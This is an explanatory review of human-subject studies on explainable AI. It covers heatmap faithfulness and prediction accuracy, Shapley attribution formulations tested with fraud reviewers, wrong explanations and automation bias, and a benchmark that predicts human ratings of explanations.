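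Because all three groups judged the same classes, researchers could check the associations in the existing data by testing whether localisation scores for the Grad-CAM maps also predict the errors of people who saw only Guided Backpropagation. If the scores predict those errors as well as they predict the Grad-CAM group's, they reflect something about the classes, because the Guided Backpropagation group never saw the Grad-CAM maps. A new experiment could avoid the problem by giving each participant a different dozen of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Westfall and colleagues note that the standard analysis is correct when every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli.

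## The 2026 experiment that varied how correct explanations were

The correlational studies of 2022 and 2025 compared existing methods, whose maps differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as faithfulness, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one of these. They also used trained networks, whose correct attributions are unknown, so they could only estimate faithfulness.

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment they released in March 2026 and revised in November. They simulated the data and the classifier, so they knew the correct explanation for every case. They then made some explanations wrong by a fixed amount and kept everything else about them the same.

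### One heatmap, moved sideways

Each case was a curve of 200 time points with unlabelled axes. The researchers started with a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random step at each point. They then added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) over 30 neighbouring points at a random position. The added shape was hard to find by eye because the random walk has hills and dips of its own. With steps of 0.15, it typically drifts by about 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 points, which is nearly the height of the added peak (1).

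The instructions presented the labels as an AI's decisions, but there was no AI. The label was A whenever the researchers had added a peak and B whenever they had added a valley.

A heatmap over the curve marked the points that the AI had supposedly used. For about a quarter of the participants, it highlighted the 30 points with the added shape. For the others, the researchers slid the highlight left or right until 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it lay on those points, a shift of about 4.5, 9 or 13.5 points. The colours, smoothness and width stayed the same. All the heatmaps, including the "100 per cent" version, contained some random noise to make them look like real attributions.

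The highlight's position was unrelated to the class, so participants couldn't infer the answer from position alone. They had to look at the curve beneath the highlight and work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The researchers could therefore keep the heatmaps on screen during the test, unlike in the 2022 experiment.

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed each of them explanations at only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 training curves, seeing the right answer after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Someone who guessed would get about half of the test curves right.

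### Accuracy fell until it was close to guessing

The intervals in this table follow from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes.

| Overlap with the true region | People | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62.3 to 75.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57.5 to 67.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 50.7 to 58.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 48.9 to 56.1 |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered five comparisons and two tests for each. The first test checks whether accuracy fell. The second, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more, meaning at least two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

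| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval | p, accuracy fell | p, fall is under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.206 |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | < 0.001 | 0.886 |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | < 0.001 | 0.956 |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | 0.006 | 0.267 |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | 0.232 | 0.001 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, and lower at 70 than at 85. Baer and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but all three differences would remain statistically significant after a correction for five.

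The experiment doesn't show that a heatmap with 85 per cent overlap is as good as a fully correct one. The difference between them wasn't significant (p > 0.05), but two conditions count as equivalent only if the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Here the interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 14.8, or about three predictions in 20, so there could be no loss or a substantial one. The step from 70 to 55 per cent wasn't significant either, but there the second test ruled out a fall of 10 points.

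The first comparison was imprecise because people's scores varied more than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct heatmaps. If the true loss at 85 per cent is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

A steady decline in accuracy to the level of guessing would look much the same as the threshold that Baer and colleagues infer, somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent overlap. A straight line from 69.0 per cent accuracy at full overlap to 54.4 at 70 per cent overlap gives 61.7 at 85 per cent overlap, close to the observed 62.5. Below 70 per cent overlap, accuracy had little room to fall. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a completely uninformative heatmap would have lowered accuracy by only about 4 more points, and the test for a fall of 10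 points was almost certain to rule one out. The flat results below 70 per cent overlap therefore don't show that further errors have no effect on people. In an easier task, accuracy might still have had room to fall.

Accuracy fell surprisingly far at 70 per cent overlap, where most of the highlight still lay on the added shape. If the peaks were symmetrical, their tips were under the highlight in all four groups, though close to its edge at 55 per cent. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have made some use of these heatmaps. The displacement may have lowered accuracy by making the rule harder to discover during training. The training results fit this explanation. The group with fully correct heatmaps had a running accuracy clearly above 50 per cent by the seventh curve, while the other groups' intervals included 50 per cent throughout. Researchers could test this explanation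 by training everyone with correct heatmaps and displacing the heatmaps only in the test.

### Who learned the rule

The best group's average of 69 per cent combines people who mastered the task with people who barely improved on guessing. Twenty-three of the group's 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. The other 28 can't have averaged more than 60 per cent, given the group's overall average.

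With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. The standard deviations in these groups were 13.1 and 12.5 points, compared with 11.2 for pure guessing. Less correct heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points. Similarly, a small rise in average accuracy in other studies could mean that a few more people understood the model and the rest learned nothing.

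Baer and colleagues can't explain why more than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps did poorly. A heatmap shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what matters there, as Colin and colleagues had argued about photographs. Some participants may never have considered the curve itself. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the highlighting, including six in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

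The answers to that question also show that some people predicted well without knowing the rule. Two researchers checked each answer for any mention of local peaks or valleys. They found one in 14 of 51 answers at 100 per cent overlap, 17 of 51 at 85, 4 of 50 at 70 and 2 of 48 at 55. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

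Luck doesn't explain these eleven people's scores, since a guesser gets 16 or more right about once in 170 attempts. They may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, though short written answers are also hard to classify. Conversely, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern at 85 per cent overlap got fewer than 16 curves right. An auditor who has to write down what a model relies on needs to know the rule itself, and a good forward-simulation score doesn't guarantee that they do.

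People's ratings of their own understanding poorly reflected how well they had performed. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap, although most people at both levels were close to guessing.

Participants rated five statements about the explanations. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with their accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were near zero. This was partly unavoidable in the two lowest groups. At 55 per cent overlap, guessing alone would produce about four-fifths of the variance in scores, so no rating could have correlated closely with them. The result at 85 per cent is more informative, because some participants there still did well and others didn't, yet most ratings were barely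 related to how well they did.

Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may reflect understanding only when explanations are correct, which could account for some of the earlier conflicts between ratings and performance. The analysis was exploratory, and the groups were small for comparing correlations. With 51 people per group, correlations of 0.35 and zero would not differ significantly.

### What a small gain in faithfulness is worth

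This experiment gives better evidence than the earlier correlations that faithfulness matters, because the heatmaps differed only in faithfulness. Between 70 and 100 per cent overlap, accuracy rose by 14.6 points, or about half a point for each point of overlap. At that rate, a new method that improved overlap by 2 points would yield about one more correct prediction in 100. Confirming such a gain would take about 4,000 people per group, if their scores varied as much as they did at 85 per cent overlap. The gain also depends on the starting point, since raising overlap from 55 to 70 per cent brought no detectable benefit.

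Developers can't apply these figures directly to a faithfulness leaderboard, which usually ranks methods by what happens when researchers remove or alter features. Nobody knows what deletion score corresponds to 85 per cent overlap, and the two kinds of measure may rank explanations differently. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared them on eight artificial datasets. They trained networks to classify time series that contained a known signal, then computed attributions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They measured how much the attributions overlapped with the signal, and whether altering the highest-scoring points hurt the prediction more than altering the lowest-scoring ones. The two measures correlated weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations.

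That result doesn't show which measure is wrong, because a trained network may rely on only part of the signal. In the 2026 experiment, the simulated AI followed exactly the rule that defined the two classes, so the correct explanation was certain. But this also meant the experiment couldn't test one of the main uses of explanations, which is to reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. A real model may rely on the snow behind a husky, for example, and then a correct heatmap can point to something irrelevant to the task. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether correct heatmaps help people notice one.

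The experiment was also limited by its simple task, which had one rule involving one region of one curve. The only error in the heatmaps was a sideways shift. Real attributions may be scattered or may consistently favour the wrong kind of feature, and people may cope better or worse with those errors. Participants had a heatmap for every test curve, so their scores don't show whether they could predict the AI without one. Because every group saw heatmaps, the experiment also can't show whether a heatmap with 55 per cent overlap is useless or draws people away from the right part of the curve.

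### Experiments with plainly wrong explanations

Earlier experiments had also given people wrong explanations on purpose, but they measured people's decisions with an AI's advice rather than their predictions of what the AI would do. They also defined "wrong" differently. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) and a later study by several of the same researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the AI's label. An explanation could fail this test and still be faithful if the model had relied on an irrelevant cue.

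The later study, *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. GPT-4o supplied the advice and written explanations. The advice was always correct, but the wrong explanations described features of the other styles. Participants classified twelve buildings with support, then six alone, and finally described each style in their own words.

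| Support | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had support, people did significantly worse with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.021). The advice was always right, so anyone who ignored the explanation and copied the label would have scored 100 per cent. Wrong explanations could therefore lower scores only by leading people to reject correct advice. But people given wrong explanations did not do significantly worse than people given the advice alone.

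Spitzer and colleagues' own test doesn't support their further claim that wrong explanations significantly impaired people's ability to do the task alone (p = 0.085). The group given correct explanations had already scored about 7 points higher than the group given wrong ones before the experiment proper began. From the first test to the last, the group with correct explanations improved by 13.7 points and the group with wrong explanations by 11.2. The evidence is a little better for the written descriptions, where wrong explanations led to significantly lower scores than advice alone (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower scores than correct explanations.

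People may not notice that an explanation has misled them. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked the odd word out but said the remaining words were colours, when they were names of flowers. When the chatbot's answer was right, students were less accurate if the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001), but not significantly less confident (p = 0.086). The two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the gap in accuracy may be due to differences in puzzle difficulty.

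Morrison and colleagues had 136 people, 83 of them experts, identify birds in twelve photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right half the time. Half of the explanations were wrong, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Some participants saw written explanations. Others saw three photographs that the AI treated as similar. These explanations counted as wrong if at least two of the photographs showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

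Non-experts were right 48.8 per cent of the time with correct written explanations and 42.9 per cent with wrong ones. With example photographs, the figures were 49.3 and 36.7 per cent. When non-experts started with a wrong answer and the AI's answer was right, wrong photographs made them significantly less likely to switch to it. Wrong text had no significant effect.

Experts did better than the AI alone with either kind of explanation, and wrong photographs sometimes helped them. When an expert had identified the bird correctly and the AI named the wrong one, the expert kept the right answer 57 per cent of the time with wrong photographs and 29 per cent with correct ones. Photographs that don't match the AI's label show that something is wrong, whereas three that do match make a wrong label look convincing. The displaced heatmaps in the 2026 experiment gave no such warning because they looked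 just like the correct ones.

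## Eight kinds of Shapley attribution tested with fraud analysts

A real model's prediction can have several correct explanations, even within one method, whereas each curve in the experiment with displaced heatmaps had exactly one. Shapley values, for example, depend on the rule for replacing missing features. In April 2026, a team mostly from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, released a comparison of eight such rules. The team scored the resulting explanations with computed metrics, then showed them to people who had to judge cases.

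### What replaces a missing feature

With only two features, the Shapley formula is short:

φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Here v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S keep their actual values and a replacement rule fills in the rest. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes the known faults of SHAP scores entirely to the choice of v, not to Shapley's formula.

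Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 1 to payments made at night and 0 to all others, and ignores whether the device is new. Half of all payments happen at night and half come from new devices. The two features are correlated, since 80 per cent of payments from new devices happen at night. We want to explain the score of a night-time payment from a new device.

The marginal rule replaces a missing feature with its value in a randomly chosen payment. The average score is then 1 if we know the time and 0.5 if we don't, so "night" gets 0.5 and "new device" gets 0. The conditional rule draws only from payments that match the features we already know. Knowing that the device is new raises the expected score to 0.8, which gives:

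- night: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.35
- new device: ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.15

The conditional rule credits the device even though the model does not use it. That would mislead an engineer debugging the model, but it is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know which facts about a payment are associated with a high score.

| Formulation | What replaces a missing feature | Night | New device |
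|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform | A random value from the allowed range | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal | Values from a random real case | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint-marginal | A value for each feature from a different random case | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | Values from real cases that match the known features | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Counterfactual | Values from the smallest change that flips the decision | 1 | 0 |
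| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range (here, low scores) | 1 | 0 |

The marginal and joint-marginal rules differ only when several features are missing and the model combines them. If the model flagged only payments that were both at night and from a new device, a random real payment might score 0.4 on average, while one whose two features were drawn separately might score 0.25. For a flagged payment, each feature would get 0.3 under the marginal rule and 0.375 under the joint-marginal rule. Drawing features separately can also produce impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old account whose owner joined last week.

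The Feedzai team left out formulations that require a causal model of the data or a generative model of realistic inputs, partly because they are too slow for payment systems that have to respond in milliseconds.

### One kind of approximator and one screen

Four of the five datasets are public and cover health risks in pregnancy, German loan applicants, income, and home-equity credit. The fifth has 54 features and covers card payments, the kind of data Feedzai works with. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce the fraud results. The team trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model on each dataset.

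Computing exact Shapley values for 54 features would require evaluating about 18 quadrillion combinations of present and missing features, so the team trained neural networks to estimate the values in one step. They used the same architecture and training procedure for all eight formulations to keep differences in speed or software from being mistaken for differences between the definitions.

Participants also used the same screen throughout. It showed the model's risk score, how that score compared with others in the dataset, and the raw features of the case. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". A control condition had no explanation. Each participant saw several conditions, which allowed comparisons within the same person.

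The network's estimates identified the correct top feature in 90 per cent of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63 per cent for conditional values and 53 per cent for counterfactual values. Some of this difference may come from noise in the reference values rather than error by the network. Even so, people who saw a counterfactual explanation often saw a poor estimate of one, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the definition from the effect of how accurately it was estimated.

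### Which formulations the metrics favoured

The team measured deletion and insertion scores, sparsity, sensitivity to slight changes in the input, and contrastivity, which here means how much the attributions change when the input changes to one that gets a different decision. For the last three, the table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 8.

| Formulation | Sparsity rank | Sensitivity rank | Contrastivity rank | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ |
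|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | **0.11** | 0.88 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | **2.81** | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | **2.15** | 6.77 | **1.47** | 0.18 | **0.95** |

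Participants found filtered conditional values and the zero baseline the most confusing, but a developer going by these numbers would probably choose one of them. Filtered conditional values come first on three of the five metrics, and the zero baseline has the best deletion score and the second-best insertion score.

### What happened in 3,735 case reviews

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, though about half of all participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. Each participant reviewed about 100 cases. For each case, they answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

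Times are multiples of the median time without an explanation, and the other results are odds ratios. For example, if people without explanations were right 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), an odds ratio of 1.19 would raise their accuracy to about 83 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Median time | Confidence | Clarity |
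|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | **1.16** (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | **0.57** (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | **1.49** (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | **1.11** (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | **0.79** (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
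| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | **1.52** (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | **1.58** (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | **1.55** (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | **1.30** (1.02–1.65) | **0.68** (0.54–0.86) |

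No formulation significantly improved accuracy, and two slowed people down. Clarity can't be compared with the control condition, as the other columns are, because people in that condition had no explanation to rate. The eight clarity ratios multiply to almost exactly 1, which suggests that each one compares a formulation with the average of all eight. People found only joint-marginal values significantly clearer than average.

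Confidence rose most with conditional and counterfactual values. If half of the decisions without an explanation were made with strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 61 per cent. The effect varied a lot, although the Feedzai team writes that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. The increase was close to zero for the uniform rule, and the result for filtered conditional values would not be statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons.

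The networks also estimated conditional and counterfactual values least accurately. People therefore became most confident with explanations that often highlighted the wrong features, even by those values' own definitions. Conditional values may have raised confidence because they also credit features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses. For example, an analyst might see two familiar warning signs on the chart, "night" and "new device", instead of one.

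### Metrics and ratings, case by case

The team also tested whether any metric predicted how people rated individual explanations, after adjusting for case difficulty, model error and participant experience. No metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, so people felt less sure when a few features dominated the explanation.

The pattern is similar across the eight formulations. Insertion scores have a rank correlation of −0.67 with clarity, and deletion scores have one of −0.41 when a low score counts as good. Neither correlation is significant with only eight formulations. If the deletion test replaces removed features with zeros, it will also favour attributions computed with a zero baseline.

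These analyses concern ratings rather than decisions. The team concludes that the metrics are also decoupled from "decision utility", but accuracy hardly differed between formulations, so there was little for a metric to predict. The experiment shows that an explanation can score well on the metrics without feeling clear. It can't show whether a metric would identify which explanations improve decisions, because that would require a task where some of them do.

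### Is this automation bias?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The Feedzai team sees a severe risk of this bias when confidence rises but accuracy stays flat.

That combination isn't enough to establish automation bias. Someone who relies too heavily on a model will accept its correct answers as well as its mistakes, so if the model is better than the person, following it more closely raises overall accuracy. To detect automation bias, researchers would have to check whether people accepted the model's wrong scores more often with an explanation than without. The published effects average over right and wrong scores.

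The higher confidence may be justified. People who are right four times out of five but say they are confident in only half of their decisions have some reason to feel surer. The team reports how much confidence rose, but not whether it matched accuracy better or worse afterwards.

The accuracy result is also less certain than "flat" suggests. Averaged over the eight formulations, the odds ratio is 0.95 for accuracy and 1.29 for confidence. If the reviews were spread evenly over the nine conditions, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 0.72 to 1.26 and 1.07 to 1.56. These intervals overlap, so the data don't rule out a small gain in accuracy alongside the gain in confidence. At a starting accuracy of 80 per cent, the accuracy interval runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 3. A large average benefit is unlikely, but a single formulation could still have helped. The upper limit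 for joint-marginal values corresponds to a gain of about 7 points.

The explanations may have had little to add because participants already had the model's score and the raw features. Participants' accuracy depended far more on the model's error than on the explanation. A one-unit increase in that error, on the study's scale, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19. We would expect this if participants mostly followed the score, but it could also be that some cases are hard for both people and models.

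*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the available information, which puts an upper limit on the value of any explanation. In a reanalysis of two text-classification experiments, people could have improved their accuracy by roughly 10 and 15 per cent over having only the AI's prediction if they had fully used the information in the features. The same calculation for the fraud data would show whether the explanations failed or had nothing to contribute.

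The participants are another reason for caution, because most of the 37 were not professional analysts, and for each dataset a majority said they weren't familiar with the data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence for automation bias when domain experts did tasks from their own work. The study's five professional analysts were about 12 per cent faster at the median, with no significant difference in accuracy or confidence, but five people are too few to tell us much about the profession.

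The team recommends conditional values to designers as one of the clearer options, but also warns against them for inflating confidence. The results better support joint-marginal values, which were the clearest, had the highest accuracy estimate and did not significantly raise confidence. However, the accuracy estimate could easily be due to chance.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

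In the fraud experiment, the model's score and the explanation appeared together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead showed the AI's answer before the explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either an occlusion heatmap or an explanation written by a language model. They could change their answer at each step.

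| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), which didn't improve accuracy further. The Feedzai team found the same pattern, but it was less clear-cut. Cohen and colleagues found that the explanation's effect didn't differ significantly by whether the AI was right or wrong. No participants saw the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from having more time to think.

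The pattern didn't hold in another experiment by the same researchers. On questions from a law-school admission test, people were right 48.5 per cent of the time with only the AI's answer and 72.5 per cent with a written explanation from a language model. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, but they can't check a heatmap or a bar chart that way.

### Attributions in other professional decisions

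Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a hospital AI system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The system shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, which clinical measurements contributed most, and a written recommendation. Clinicians felt more confident with it (p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding (p = 0.023), but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. This looks like the fraud result, but the study compared the whole system with no AI, so the attributions may not have contributed to the rise in confidence.

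Nurse schedulers reacted differently. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), they welcomed explanations of the AI's advice, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow it. But the explanations didn't change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which would be a concern if the explanation were wrong, even though their confidence stayed the same.

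The most favourable result for attributions comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Kraft, Theissler and colleagues had eight professional scorers mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Sometimes the AI only suggested events, and sometimes it also showed attributions, confidence scores and its decision threshold. Kraft and colleagues report that the extra information improved performance by about 18 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent when scorers used the AI to check work they had already done.

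Most of the 18 per cent comes from how they measured performance. They divided each scorer's F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms, by the AI's F1 score on the same recording. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on the two recordings used with explanations.

| Condition | Scorers with AI (F1) | AI alone (F1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
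| Checking, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Checking, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Without division by the AI's score, the average advantage of explanations shrinks from 18 per cent to about 3, and the advantage when checking from 30 per cent to about 13. The division sensibly allows for recordings of different difficulty, but it assumes that recordings that are hard for the AI are equally hard for people. Each condition had only one recording, so nobody can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the patient.

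These F1 scores measure agreement with the kind of annotations that the AI was trained on, and AI help raised the scorers' average from 0.42 to 0.56. But on the recordings that scorers first marked by hand, their average against an expert consensus was 0.57 with or without AI help, because with help they caught more real events and also accepted more false ones. Scorers generally added more of the AI's suggestions when they saw explanations, which is closer to direct evidence of over-reliance than anything in the fraud experiment.

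A much larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They call this analysis exploratory because studies with explanations may also differ in their tasks, users and models. Generative AI usually gives explanations in words, so the result may also be weak evidence about feature scores.

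More direct comparisons among specialists have been less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed decisions by expert dermatologists and found that advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone. In a loan-approval experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found no overall difference in accuracy between the AI's advice alone and advice with various explanations, including Shapley contributions.

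Analysts may also reject attribution charts for practical reasons. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts complained that SHAP charts took a long time to interpret and required them to know how the model defined its features. After developers added summaries written by a language model, analysts said they could decide more quickly whether an alert deserved a closer look. This evidence comes from their feedback and doesn't include any measure of whether their decisions were right.

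## Predicting people's ratings of explanations with a trained model

Researchers wrote the formulas for deletion, sparseness and the other metrics without measuring what people think of an explanation. Another approach is to collect people's ratings of many explanations and train a model to predict the ratings of new ones. A developer could then estimate how people would rate a new method without running a study each time. The model would still predict only how useful people think an explanation is, and in the 2026 experiment with displaced heatmaps, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance.

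### 633,000 ratings from 24 people

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built PASTA, the largest collection of such ratings, and describe it in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They took 250 images from each of four datasets, which cover scenes, everyday objects and animals, monuments, and a mix of cats, dogs and cars. They explained seven kinds of classifier with 20 methods. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six list concepts that counted towards the output, such as "wheel" or "muzzle". They used 46 combinations of method and classifier, and raters saw about 21 of them for each image, or 21,100 explanations in all.

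The 24 raters were based in India and aged 19 to 37. They received training and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Five of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, which gives the total of 633,000 ratings. (The paper also puts each person's task at 147 explanations, but reaching the total would take about 4,400 each, so 147 may be the size of one batch.)

The table gives two rank correlations for each question. The first compares the trained model's predictions with the most common of the five ratings, and the second does the same for a single rater.

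| Question | Criterion | Trained model | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with how I would explain the class? | Trustworthiness | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | Trustworthiness | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | Complexity | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could many people understand it, whatever their background? | Objectivity | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | Robustness | 0.21 | 0.85 |
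| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | Robustness | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The first two questions come closest to measuring faithfulness, but raters had no way to check what the model had used. Kazmierczak and colleagues at one point describe the answers as ratings of the explanations' "faithfulness to the model", though they acknowledge elsewhere that people cannot judge faithfulness. The answers suggest that raters relied on their own expectations. For each combination of method and classifier, the average ratings on the two questions differ by at most 0.02, so on average raters trusted explanations about as much as they agreed with them.

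Fifteen of the raters later ranked five qualities of an explanation, putting trustworthiness first and expectedness fourth. Yet they ranked the question about their own expectations as the most important of the six questions.

### How the trained model predicts a rating

The model works in three steps:

1. It passes the photograph, with the heatmap drawn over it, through an image encoder that other researchers had trained to match pictures with text. For a list of concepts, it uses the matching text encoder.
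2. It adds the classifier's predicted label to the encoder's output.
3. A small neural network with two hidden layers turns the result into a rating.

Only the last step needs training on the ratings. A linear scorer did somewhat worse on the first question, with a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.50.

A correlation of 0.50 is useful for comparing large numbers of explanations but unreliable for judging a single one. The typical error on the first question was about one point on the five-point scale. The model did about as well on the second question but much worse on the other four. For the two robustness questions, the model seems to have received only the original map, so it had to predict how much the map would change without the changed version.

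Single raters' measured accuracy is far higher than the model's, but it is inflated because each rater's own answer seems to count towards the most common answer. Five people who chose ratings at random would each match the most common of their five answers about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if their own answer were excluded.

The test is also easier than it sounds. Kazmierczak and colleagues kept the test images and explanation methods out of the training data, but they treated each of the 46 combinations as a separate method, so Grad-CAM on one network could be in the training data while Grad-CAM on another was in the test data.

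They also tried the model on RISE and Guided Backpropagation maps, which it had not seen in training, and compared its ratings with an older benchmark of human expectations. They report that the rankings agree, but the two match only in placing Guided Backpropagation last. The benchmark puts RISE ahead of Grad-CAM, while the model gives Grad-CAM 3.15, RISE 3.11 and Guided Backpropagation 1.85. By contrast, the 2025 comparison by Kares and colleagues found nearly equal satisfaction ratings for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, though it asked people a different question.

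### Why a faithful map can get a low rating

The trained model receives a photograph, a heatmap and a label, but no information about how the classifier works. Suppose one classifier recognises huskies by the muzzle and another by the snow. If both label the same photograph "husky" and both are shown with the same heatmap highlighting the muzzle, the model must predict the same rating for each, although the heatmap is wrong about the second classifier.

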